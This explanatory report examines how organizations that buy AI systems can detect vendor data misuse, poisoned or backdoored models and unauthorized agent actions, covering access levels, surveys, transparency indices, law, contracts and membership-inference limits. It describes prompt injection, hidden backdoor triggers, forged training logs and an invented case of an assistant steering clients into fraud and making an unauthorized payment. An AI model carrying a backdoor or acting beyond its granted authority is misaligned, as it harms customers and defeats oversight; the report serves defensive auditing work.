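# Detecting data misuse, poisoning and unauthorized actions in AI systems bought from vendors

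## What a customer can and cannot see in a vendor's AI system

Organizations often buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems rather than build them. A bank might subscribe to an assistant for its advisers, or a hospital might find that one has been added to the scheduling software it already uses. The company that built the AI system (the vendor) keeps most of it on its own computers. The organization that bought it (the customer, often called the "deployer" in laws) sends in questions and documents and receives answers, recommendations and sometimes completed actions, but usually cannot inspect how the system produces them.

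This matters little until the customer suspects that the vendor trained a model on the customer's files, that somebody tampered with the model, or that the assistant did something nobody had allowed. Whether the customer can confirm the suspicion depends mostly on which parts of the system it can reach, and the system has many parts besides the model.

### The layers of a bought system

The bottom layer is the training data, the text, images and records from which the model learned. A developer uses it to produce a base model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to fit the base model to a particular job.

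The application then adds other layers around the model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before it reads the user's words. A document store holds files that the system searches for relevant passages, which it gives to the model with the question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Tools let the model send messages, change records or make payments, and an AI system that acts through tools is called an agent. Subcontractors can supply any of these layers. The firm that sells the assistant may rent its model from a second company and its computers from a third.

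Who holds what depends on how the customer buys. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, set out a division of duties in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). It covers, among other arrangements, finished applications, hosted platforms on which the customer builds its own application, and bare rented computers on which the customer runs a model itself. Simplified, the division looks like this:

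| Layer | Finished application | Hosted platform | Rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor | Customer decides, platform runs it | Customer |
| System prompt | Application developer | Customer | Customer |
| Retrieved documents | Application developer | Shared | Customer |
| Instructions for using tools | Application developer | Provider of the agent platform | Customer |

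CoSAI is assigning accountability here, which is not quite the same as access. For instance, a customer whose own files fill the document store still has the originals, but may not have the copy that the system searched on a given day. Still, the party accountable for a layer can usually inspect it, and the finished-application column never lists the customer as that party.

The vendor's own view is limited too. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced by hand the datasets and earlier models used to make or test 15 families of large models. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 items, some of them nine steps back from the finished model. These are minimum counts, because the researchers could record only what had been disclosed. AI systems also depend on ordinary software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026)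 found that 48 open-source projects of the kind AI systems run on use 11,508 packages, including indirect dependencies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each company in such a chain has only a limited view of the whole, and that companies tend to lose sight of data when it passes from one organization to another. Even an honest vendor may therefore be unable to answer a customer's reasonable question.

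### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Security researchers classify investigators by what they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies this scheme to AI systems that have gone wrong. Black-box access lets an investigator only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds the records of the deployment (logs, prompts, document stores, tool calls) but not the model's weights or training data. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations and, in the fullest case, the training data and the process that produced the model. Real cases fit these categories less neatly, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

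Terms such as "grey-box" and "white-box" access can be misleading, so a customer should check what they cover in any contract. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "grey-box" for partial access to the inside of the model itself, such as the activity of some of its artificial neurons. They put training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the training data. A vendor could therefore offer "white-box access" in good faith and still leave out the training data, which a customer would need to settle a dispute about that data.

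Black-box access lets investigators test the actual system as often as they like, whereas a document about the system might be out of date or wrong. But Casper and colleagues explain why this access is not enough. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they guess which ones matter and miss faults that appear only under unusual conditions. They also can't study the system's parts separately. If a filter catches a bad answer before it reaches the screen, the tester sees a well-behaved system and learns nothing about the model behind the filter.

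Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a business that deploys someone else's model as the standard grey-box investigator, and they consider this the most common position in practice. That seems right for a customer that builds its own application on a hosted platform, since the prompts, the documents and many of the tool calls pass through systems it controls. It seems optimistic for the buyer of a finished product, because the vendor runs the application, keeps the logs and decides how much of them to show the customer. In its guidance on shared responsibility, Microsoft describes security controls as something a provider "might choose to expose". When the AI is one feature inside other software, such as a ranking of job applicants in a personnel package, the customer may see only the ranking, which is effectively black-box access.

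Microsoft also advises organizations to begin with finished products, because these require the least expertise and responsibility from the buyer. The advice is sensible on those grounds, but it steers newcomers toward the products that give them the least visibility. Customization helps only a little. According to Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026), customers who configure a vendor's model and supply their own data still have limited visibility into the underlying model, and a vendor's update can change its behaviour without warning.

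### Three failures, and the evidence that would settle each

Data misuse means any use of a customer's data beyond what the customer agreed to, such as training a model that the vendor's other clients also use. The decisive evidence is a record of what went into each training run, traced back to the original files. The vendor or a subcontractor holds that record, while the customer knows only what it sent and what the contract allowed. A single training run that used the files proves misuse, but ruling it out requires a complete account of every run. Even a complete list of files might not be enough. Hong and colleagues describe how developers use models to rewrite existing data or generate new data from it, so a customer's documents could reach a training set in wording that a search for the originals would miss.

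A customer is in a much better position to detect unauthorized actions, meaning decisions or acts by a deployed system outside the authority the customer gave it. The customer can compare a record of what the agent did with a record of what it was allowed to do. For the first, CoSAI asks for logs of each tool call with its parameters, of human overrides, and of attempts to cross a boundary. The customer has the second if it wrote down what it allowed. Even where the vendor keeps the agent's logs, the payment system or database on the receiving end has its own entries, and the customer often controls those. So a customer can frequently establish that an unauthorized action took place, but may not be able to establish why, because the cause may lie inside the model.

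Poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data or model weights to change how a model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, an input or circumstance the attacker chooses. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters directly. A supplier further up the supply chain is one party that could carry out model poisoning.

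Altering a model's weights after training and poisoning its training data leave different traces. A vendor can check for altered weights if it computed a cryptographic hash of them when training ended. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so if the weights now in service produce the same code, nobody has altered them since. This check cannot detect data poisoning, because the poison was already in the model when the vendor computed the hash. To find poisoned data, an investigator needs the training samples and a history of where each came from. For a base model, the original developer, which may not be the vendor, usually holds both.

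A model can also learn from bad data that nobody planted. According to Hong and colleagues' reading of the technical report on Claude 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, developers inadvertently trained an early version on false statements that its predecessor, Claude 3, had invented, and the new model repeated them. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, warns that third-party data may be wrong by accident or by malice, and that later models built on a compromised one can inherit the fault. An accident and an attack can look identical to a customer, because in both cases the model confidently repeats something false. The difference is who put the data there and why, and inspecting the model's weights won't reveal a motive. The NSA recommends that model developers certify that their training data contains no known compromised material.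 A vendor can truthfully certify this and still ship a poisoned model, because the certification doesn't cover compromised data the vendor doesn't know about.

### Evidence withheld and evidence nobody can read

A customer may lack usable evidence about a vendor's AI system because the vendor withholds it or because nobody can interpret what is available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions both problems when it argues that publishing more information cannot by itself create trust, since many key details are confidential, often legitimately, and experts are needed to make sense of them. The two problems have different remedies. A contract, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement or a court can overcome a vendor's refusal, but interpreting a model that nobody yet understands requires better science.

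*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls large language models opaque "in practice and in principle", and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that even their developers struggle to interpret how the models reach decisions. Investigators with white-box access can still try to trace a behaviour back to particular training examples, compare the weights with a known good copy, or look at the model's internal activity as it answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators rather than automatic proof, because in large models these methods are often approximate, dependent on assumptions and hard to reproduce. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they support. They judge the two highest grades not yet feasible, and only the highest would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception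 by the company.

With white-box access, the vendor no longer withholds the model's internals, though they remain hard to interpret. Any competent engineer can read a list of training files or a log of payments, so detecting data misuse and unauthorized actions is largely a matter of getting access to those records. But a customer could have every weight of a poisoned model and still not find the backdoor.

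### The financial firm's assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply these distinctions to an invented incident. A regulated financial advisory firm buys an assistant from a vendor. It works from a system prompt, a document store and each client's past conversations, and it can carry out transactions through a tool that has policy checks built around it. Within a few weeks it is steering clients into a fraudulent product, and in the end it makes a transaction that nobody authorized.

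They list five possible causes. One is prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in material the model will read, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction.

| Possible cause | Evidence that bears on it | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | The fine-tuning examples and the weights | Vendor |
| Corrupted entry in the document store | The store as it stood at the time | Firm, if it kept a copy |
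| Prompt injection | Recorded prompts and client conversations | Firm |
| Update to the model | The model before and after the change | Vendor |
| Weakness in the checks on the transaction tool | Tool-call records and policy-check logs | Firm |

A regulator arriving from outside starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. For the rest it has to ask.

In the story each party reaches a different conclusion. The firm replays events and finds that the suspect entry in the document store does not reproduce the steering on its own, and that the policy checks ran as configured. This rules out a malfunction in the checks, but it does not show that the firm had configured them well, and an unauthorized payment did get through. The vendor connects the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The regulator shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it cannot tell whether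 the fault was in the model or in what the model was reading, and it learns that the vendor has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate confidence in the vendor's finding as high, in the firm's as medium and in the regulator's as low.

This investigation is a thought experiment from a position paper, and its culprit and confidence ratings are invented. In real cases too, the party harmed first often has the least access to the evidence that would best explain the harm. The firm in the example is fortunate that its vendor investigates honestly and reports a fault in its own product. If the vendor had said its fine-tuning data was clean, the firm would have had no way to check.

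### False positive rate and AUROC

An investigator who cannot access the records has to draw conclusions from the system's behaviour, usually with a statistical test that scores how suspicious each document or model looks. These tests make mistakes, which researchers describe with two figures in particular.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags. When misuse is rare, even a test with a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose a test examines 1,010 documents, 10 of which the vendor trained on. If it flags all 10 and wrongly flags 20 of the other 1,000, its false positive rate is 2%, but two-thirds of its 30 flags are wrong.

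AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so it measures how well the scores separate the two groups overall. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a test might give scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three documents that the vendor trained on, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that it did not. In five of the six guilty-innocent pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, the guilty document scores higher, so the AUROC is five-sixths, or about 0.83. To avoid any false accusations, a customer would have to flag only scores above 0.5, and would then miss one of the three documents that the vendor used.

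## What customers report and what vendors disclose

Customers who want to know what a vendor has done with their data, or with the model, usually start by asking. The vendor fills in a questionnaire, hands over a certificate or points to its published documents, and the two sides sign a contract. This is cheaper than any technical test, and many customers do no further checking.

### What British financial firms say about the AI they buy

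Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), regularly survey financial firms about their AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is based on answers from 118 firms. Among those using AI or planning to, 34% said they had a "complete understanding" of the technology they used and 46% said they had only a "partial" one. The regulators attributed the gap in understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves.

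The 34%, perhaps the more surprising figure, may reflect the fact that most AI in these firms in 2024 was simpler than a large language model, whose inner workings are poorly understood. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, made up only 17% of reported uses. Gradient boosting, a much older method that combines many small decision trees, made up 32%, and a bank that builds such a model can understand it very well. Outside suppliers provided the largest shares of AI in human resources (65%) and in risk and compliance (64%), so the departments most likely to investigate a suspicious vendor mostly used vendors' AI themselves.

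The regulators published a successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026, with 196 respondents. This time they separated bought systems from those built in-house. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for their own systems, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For the bought systems that mattered most to their business, 81% relied at least partly on vendor assurance and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

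Bought AI has also moved into more important work. In 2024, outside suppliers provided about a third of all AI systems and 35% of those that firms rated "high materiality", meaning that a failure could affect many customers or the firm's finances. By 2026, the share of all systems had risen to 39% and the share of high-materiality systems to 53%, Wraight reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

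A few large purchasers could have produced much of that jump, because only about 7% of the reported systems had the high rating and ten firms accounted for 62% of those. The survey was voluntary, as Whittaker notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, and both the mix of firms and the scope of the questions differed from 2024. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full version. The regulators asked different questions about understanding in the two surveys, so the 34% from 2024 and the 24% from 2026 are not evidence that understanding fell.

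The findings on unauthorized actions are more reassuring. Four-fifths of the firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents make recommendations that a person then decides on and carries out, so the firm at least has a record of who acted. Fewer than 10% of firms had, or planned to have, agents that approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The financial firm's assistant in the previous section, with its transaction tool, would still be unusual in Britain.

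Lewis Silkin reports that human approval, pre-deployment review and checks on vendors were widespread among the firms, while continuing monitoring, periodic review and tests for data leakage were much less common. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that in late 2025 several participants argued that understanding a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for complex AI, and that firms should put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. That position is reasonable, but it depends on firms doing the kind of monitoring that Lewis Silkin found to be much less common.

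### Surveys by companies that sell the remedy

American chief information security officers (CISOs) gave even less encouraging answers in Panorays' *The 2026 CISO Survey*, which questioned 200 of them. Panorays sells software for managing vendor risk, so it benefits when CISOs report managing that risk badly. According to SC Media's *Only 15% of CISOs say they have visibility into third-party risk*, 15% claimed full visibility into third-party security risks. Panorays' chief executive describes the same 15% as able to map their entire supply chain, which sounds like a harder test. The question concerned suppliers in general, so a CISO in the 15% might still not know how any vendor had trained its model.

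Only 41% monitored risk beyond their direct suppliers, which matters when the company selling an assistant rents its model from another company. Only 22% had a formal process for vetting AI tools. Help Net Security's *CISOs flag gaps in third-party risk management* adds that many organizations put AI vendors through the same general process as every other supplier, even though their CISOs consider AI vendors a distinct kind of risk.

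Banks gave similar answers in a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI software to banks. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 19% had real-time monitoring for model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs), and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crossed a preset limit. It also reports that 63% would use a black-box model if it performed better than one they could explain. That figure measures willingness rather than actual use, and the question somewhat encouraged that answer by stipulating that the black-box model performed better.

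In the survey, 92% of respondents said they knew of at least one large language model in their bank that somebody had developed or was running outside formal governance. If that figure is roughly right, many banks have systems about which nobody has sent the vendor a questionnaire.

These surveys record what customers believe and which controls they have, so none of them can show how often vendors misuse data, ship poisoned models or supply agents that exceed their authority. A customer who cannot detect misuse would report none, so a low count of incidents would be poor evidence that vendors behave well.

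### What developers publish about their models

A customer can also read what the developers of the underlying models have made public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 indicators, each of which covers whether the company has disclosed a particular thing. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled the evidence themselves, partly using AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

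The average score in 2025 was just under 41 out of 100, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop reflects changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. In 2024 they had also required every company to submit a report, which produced a lot of new information. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost only 2 points, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

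Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with computing power, how customers use the models and the effects of that use. The indicator most relevant to a customer worried about data misuse is whether the developer discloses the five largest sources of "usage data", meaning data from its own products, that went into the model. A companion indicator is whether it discloses how it tells users of those products about this. A developer could satisfy both by naming its chat application and describing the notice in its terms. A customer that uses the named product would have good reason to worry, but still couldn't tell whether its own files were among the data.

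The index is less useful for detecting poisoning. One indicator covers whether any third party has direct access to the training data, which is the least an outsider would need to look for tampered samples. Another covers which earlier models the new one derives from, and so which suppliers might have passed on a fault. Answers about version numbers and change logs can help a customer find out when the model behind its application changed. These indicators measure whether a company answered, and Wan and colleagues could not inspect the data centres to check that the answers were true.

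Business customers have better options than the average suggests. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to companies, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Vendors that release a model's weights are not necessarily open about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their flagship models but averaged only 30. A customer could run one of these models on its own computers and still learn very little about what went into it.

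A vendor's overall score can also hide gaps. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI overall, but it omitted two items that OpenAI disclosed. One was its policy on retaining and deleting data, which is among the first things a customer would want to read. Anyone using the index to choose a vendor should check the relevant indicators and ignore the ranking.

### What developers publish about agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, 13 of them business products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Its 45 fields for each agent include safeguards against acting outside its authority, such as monitoring, emergency stops and which actions need a person's approval. The researchers filled in the fields from public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. The developers had four weeks to correct the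 entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) had no public information. If both counts define a gap in the same way, only about 8% of the remaining fields were empty. Developers readily describe what their agents can do but say much less about how they tested them or what limits their actions. The completed fields averaged just 14 words, enough to state that an agent has activity logs but hardly enough to explain what the logs record.

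Only four agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The others might use a well-tested model, but testing how a model answers questions doesn't show how it behaves when connected to a payment system. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A customer that buys agents from two vendors as a precaution may therefore be relying on the same model, and a backdoor in that model could affect both agents.

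An earlier edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues' *The AI Agent Index* (2025), similarly found ample information on agents' capabilities but little on their safety. The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth and selects them by different criteria, so comparing the two does not show how fast disclosure has changed. Together, they suggest that the gap persisted through a year of rapid market growth.

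Both indices concern public information. A large customer can often get more under a confidentiality agreement, and in some industries the law entitles it to more.

### What the law makes vendors tell customers

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, though the ones that would help customers most do not yet apply. Article 13 requires vendors of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose between job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness, to supply instructions with the system. These must cover its purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, include information about its training data. They must also explain how the customer can collect and interpret the system's logs.

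Article 26 requires the customer to monitor the system and to keep any logs under its control for at least six months. It does not require the vendor to hand over the logs the vendor keeps, which matters to anyone who buys a finished application. Article 25 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its own suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. This should help vendors learn more about their supply chains, and customers would benefit indirectly. Article 25 also makes a customer a "provider", with all of a vendor's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

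The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they will not cover many uses of AI. Investment advice, for example, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the financial firm whose assistant promoted a fraudulent product would probably not be entitled to an Article 13 document.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The vendor of an assistant would receive this documentation, but a bank that subscribes to the assistant would not. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, the developer must state whether it used data from users of its own services, so a customer may learn of the practice. The summary describes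 sources only in broad terms, so a customer could not use it to find out whether the developer had trained on a particular contract or patient record.

None of these documents would expose a backdoor, because ordinary accuracy tests do not contain the trigger.

European financial firms have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulator the right to enter, inspect and audit. A bank could in principle use these rights to examine a vendor's training records or an agent's logs. This is the closest the law comes to giving customers the evidence itself rather than a description of it. How much the bank would find depends on what the vendor recorded and whether the vendor trained the model itself.

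The UK Treasury has designated four cloud businesses, belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as "critical third parties", and Wraight reports that regulators were due to begin overseeing them directly in July 2026. This oversight covers the resilience of the services, not what a model learned from a bank's files, and each bank remains responsible for its own checks on suppliers. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, though firms can report only those they notice.

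Since January 2025, the US health department's certification programme for health-records software has required developers to give users, including hospitals, a set list of facts about any predictive tool (such as a sepsis risk score) that they supply with certified software. The list includes what data the developer used to build the tool, how it was validated and how often it is updated. These facts help a hospital judge whether a tool suits its patients, but they would do little to reveal poisoning and would not show whether the vendor had reused the hospital's own records. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software developers.

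### Questionnaires and certificates

When the law gives customers no right to information, they send vendors security questionnaires, which typically cover how the vendor encrypts data, who can access it and what happens after a breach. Help Net Security reports that CISOs told Panorays these questionnaires are static and that periodic reviews miss changes that happen between reviews.

A questionnaire is worth sending to a vendor if it asks the right questions. If the vendor writes "we do not train on customer data", the customer can later hold it to that statement. The wording matters because "train" might not cover using documents to test a model or to generate artificial training examples for another model, and "we" might not include the company that supplies the model. For unauthorized actions, the customer can ask what the agent's logs record and who can read them, then check the answer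 against a sample log. A questionnaire reveals almost nothing about poisoning that the vendor has not discovered.

Many vendors answer with a certificate instead. The most common in the US is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional, so the customer has to check which of them the vendor chose.

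A SOC 2 report may show that only certain engineers could open customers' files. That restriction makes theft by an outsider less likely, but data misuse is often the vendor's own decision, carried out by engineers who are authorized to open the files. The accountant's tests would catch it only if the controls they examined included a ban on training on customers' files. Strict control over who can change software also makes it harder to tamper with a model's weights, but it doesn't protect against poisoned text that the developer collected from the open web.

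ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, deals specifically with AI. To earn the certificate, an organization must show that it has a system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures such as recording where data came from. This is closer to what a customer wants to know, since a vendor without such records could not answer a question about data misuse. But the certifier assesses only the organization and its procedures, and does not search the model for backdoors or trace any one customer's files. Neither certificate identifies the model now in service, which requires technical evidence such as a signed model file.

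### What a contract can add

A contract cannot make a vendor's system visible, but it can give the customer a right to be told things and a remedy when the vendor breaks its word. Lewis Silkin lists the terms that British financial firms increasingly negotiate over. The main ones would help with the three failures as follows:

| Clause | Data misuse | Poisoning | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
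| Limits on use of customer data | Makes training on it a breach, which the customer must still prove | No help | No help |
| Transparency about training data | Reveals the sources that the vendor declares | Shows where bad data could have entered | No help |
| Audit and oversight | Opens the training records, if the vendor kept them | Opens data histories and file hashes, though a backdoor may escape notice | Opens the agent's logs |
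| Incident notice | Covers misuse that the vendor finds and admits | Covers attacks that the vendor finds | Can warn of faults seen at other customers |
| Notice of model changes | May reveal a new subcontractor | Gives a date for comparing behaviour before and after | Gives the same date for checking the agent's permissions |

The audit clause is the only one that lets the customer check for itself, but it is also the hardest to use, because the customer has to know which records to ask for and how to read them. The firms already have trouble with vendors' models. In the 2026 British survey, 54% named applying "model risk management" to these models as a governance difficulty. Banks use model risk management to test and approve the models they use. It was developed for models whose workings the bank could examine.

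American healthcare organizations are trying to agree on what to demand from AI suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, which brings them together to deal with security threats, published guidance on AI from outside suppliers. According to TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk*, the council recommends model contract language on who owns the data, AI training and how well the product must perform. It also suggests AI-specific clauses in business associate agreements, the contracts that US health privacy law requires when a hospital shares patient data with a supplier. The law dates from 1996, and an agreement written for billing companies may not cover model training.

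Clauses of this kind help mainly with data misuse. They reduce a vague suspicion to a yes-or-no question of whether the vendor trained on records when the agreement said it could not. A hospital that measures the product against a performance standard might also notice a general decline, though probably not a backdoor. The council also advises hospitals to manage AI products from purchase to the end of their use, and to plan with vendors for incidents. When the contract expires, a vendor can delete a hospital's files but keep a model trained on them, so the deletion clause should cover trained models too.

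The council's task group also warned of vendors that shift risk onto healthcare organizations through one-sided contracts. Model contract language gives a small hospital a better starting point, but the vendor still has to accept it, and a customer with no alternative vendor has little bargaining power. In British finance, the three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

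### When the AI arrives after the review

Suppose a hospital reviews the vendor of its scheduling software every January. The vendor returns a questionnaire with a clean SOC 2 report for the previous year, and the product contains no AI. In March the vendor adds an assistant that summarizes appointment notes using another company's model. Patients' details now go to a company the hospital has never assessed. The vendor's January answers were all true at the time, and most still are. If nobody tells the hospital, it will learn of the change at the next January review, ten months after the vendor started sending out the notes.

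In the 2024 survey, British firms placed embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to grow most over the next three years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry members complained that firms have limited control over the changes vendors make to products that already contain AI, and that these changes often come at short notice.

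A clause requiring notice of changes might have helped the hospital, depending on its wording, but a longer questionnaire in January would not have. A clause that covers any new subcontractor handling patient data requires the vendor to disclose the company behind the model. If the clause covers only "material changes to the service", the vendor decides whether a summary button is material and has a clear incentive to decide that it isn't. The vendor may also change its data-use terms mid-contract, and such changes have already led to public disputes.

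The hospital might find this out sooner from its own records. Amir Khayat, the head of the security company Vorlon, told SC Media that security teams investigating a supplier need to know which integration it used, what that integration could reach and what data moved. He added that most teams lack a reliable list of the permissions they have granted to outside software. With such a list, the hospital would notice if the vendor requested access to appointment notes for the new assistant. But the scheduling software has had that access for years, so the vendor can pass the notes to the new model from its own servers without asking the hospital.

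## What mathematical results say about detection from outside

If the scheduling vendor trained a model on the hospital's appointment notes, the hospital's own records would not show it, but the hospital could still test the model. Anyone with black-box access can look for signs that a model has learned from a particular file or has a backdoor, which makes it misbehave on a hidden cue. Mathematical results show how much such tests can establish. The tests can detect data misuse fairly well if the customer prepares its files before handing them over, but some backdoors can evade every practical test from outside.

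### The two hypotheses behind a membership test

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Most versions use the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Loss tends to be lower on text from the training data, so an unusually low loss on a customer's contract looks like evidence that the model was trained on it.

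The difficulty is knowing what counts as unusual. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, treat the accusation as a choice between two hypotheses. They imagine that a developer has collected a dataset containing the customer's document and then flips a coin. On heads it deletes the document and trains on the rest, and on tails it trains on everything. The null hypothesis is that the model came from the dataset without the document, and the alternative is that it came from the dataset with it. To convince a judge, the customer has to show that the loss it observed would be very unlikely under the null hypothesis. In symbols, for a document x and a dataset D, it needs a small value of

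false positive rate = P(the test flags x, given a model trained on D without x).

A test for whether a model was trained on a particular document can flag the document even when it wasn't in the training data. In a laboratory, researchers can estimate how often this happens by training many models without the document and running the test on each. A customer can't do this because it doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model. Even if it knew both, retraining a large model many times would be far too expensive.

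### Why later documents and unpublished drafts do not help

Running the test on documents the model cannot have learned from, such as those written after its training ended, may give an unreliable estimate of the test's false positive rate. If the test flags 1% of these documents, the customer might report a false positive rate of 1%.

But that 1% is an average over many documents for one model. The accusation depends on how often the test would flag this one document across all the models that might have been trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two rates differ. Suppose that a model not trained on the contract has a loss on it of 0 or 1, with equal probability depending on chance in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen document. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the contract half the time, but its false positive rate measured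 on the later documents would be zero.

Later documents also mention newer events and people, so a model may have a higher loss on them for that reason alone. Some researchers reduce this difference by comparing documents from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. That only helps with documents from those few weeks, and the developer may have collected the customer's files a year earlier or updated the model after its official cutoff.

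Another proposal is to compare a model's loss on the final version of a document with its loss on unreleased drafts. Final versions are usually more polished, which could itself lower the loss. The bigger problem, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that releasing a document changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer that removed all the novels from its training data would still have trained on encyclopedia articles and reviews about Harry Potter, so its model would have a lower loss on the real text than on the Osborne version. Business documents have the same problem on a smaller scale, because emails, press releases and regulatory filings repeat the terms of a signed contract but usually not those of a discarded draft.

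Tests for whether a model was trained on an item can also flag items that only resemble its training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a trial in which an auditor presents a list of items that a company supposedly trained on. The company responds with very similar items that it can't have trained on, and the auditor's test flags those too. In their experiments, the false positive rate on such similar items was up to several thousand times the rate on the dataset as a whole. This should worry any customer whose documents come from templates, since a test might flag its lease because the vendor had trained on someone else's.

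A developer may even be able to dispute a correct finding that its model was trained on a particular item. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to forge a log of the training process. Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each small batch of examples. Wherever a batch contains the disputed item, the forger substitutes a batch that leaves it out but changes the weights almost identically. An expert who reruns the logged steps finds that they work. The method produced valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the training items in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a collection of small photographs. Those models were tiny by current standards, and I would not assume that a vendor could do the same for a large language model. The forgery failed for outliers, items so unlike the rest of the data that no substitute batch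 had the same effect.

### When membership inference has a proof

In simple settings, membership inference comes with a proof. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who collects n records, each with d measurements, and publishes an estimate of the average. The tester knows the true average of the whole population. To score a record, the tester multiplies the error in the published estimate by the record's deviation from the true average, measurement by measurement, and adds up the results.

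The score for a record outside the dataset averages zero, with a spread of at most α√d, where α is the estimate's typical error per measurement. The score for a record in the dataset averages about d/n, because an accurate estimate must correlate with the records used to compute it. When d is much larger than α²n², the scores differ enough to tell whether a record was in the dataset.

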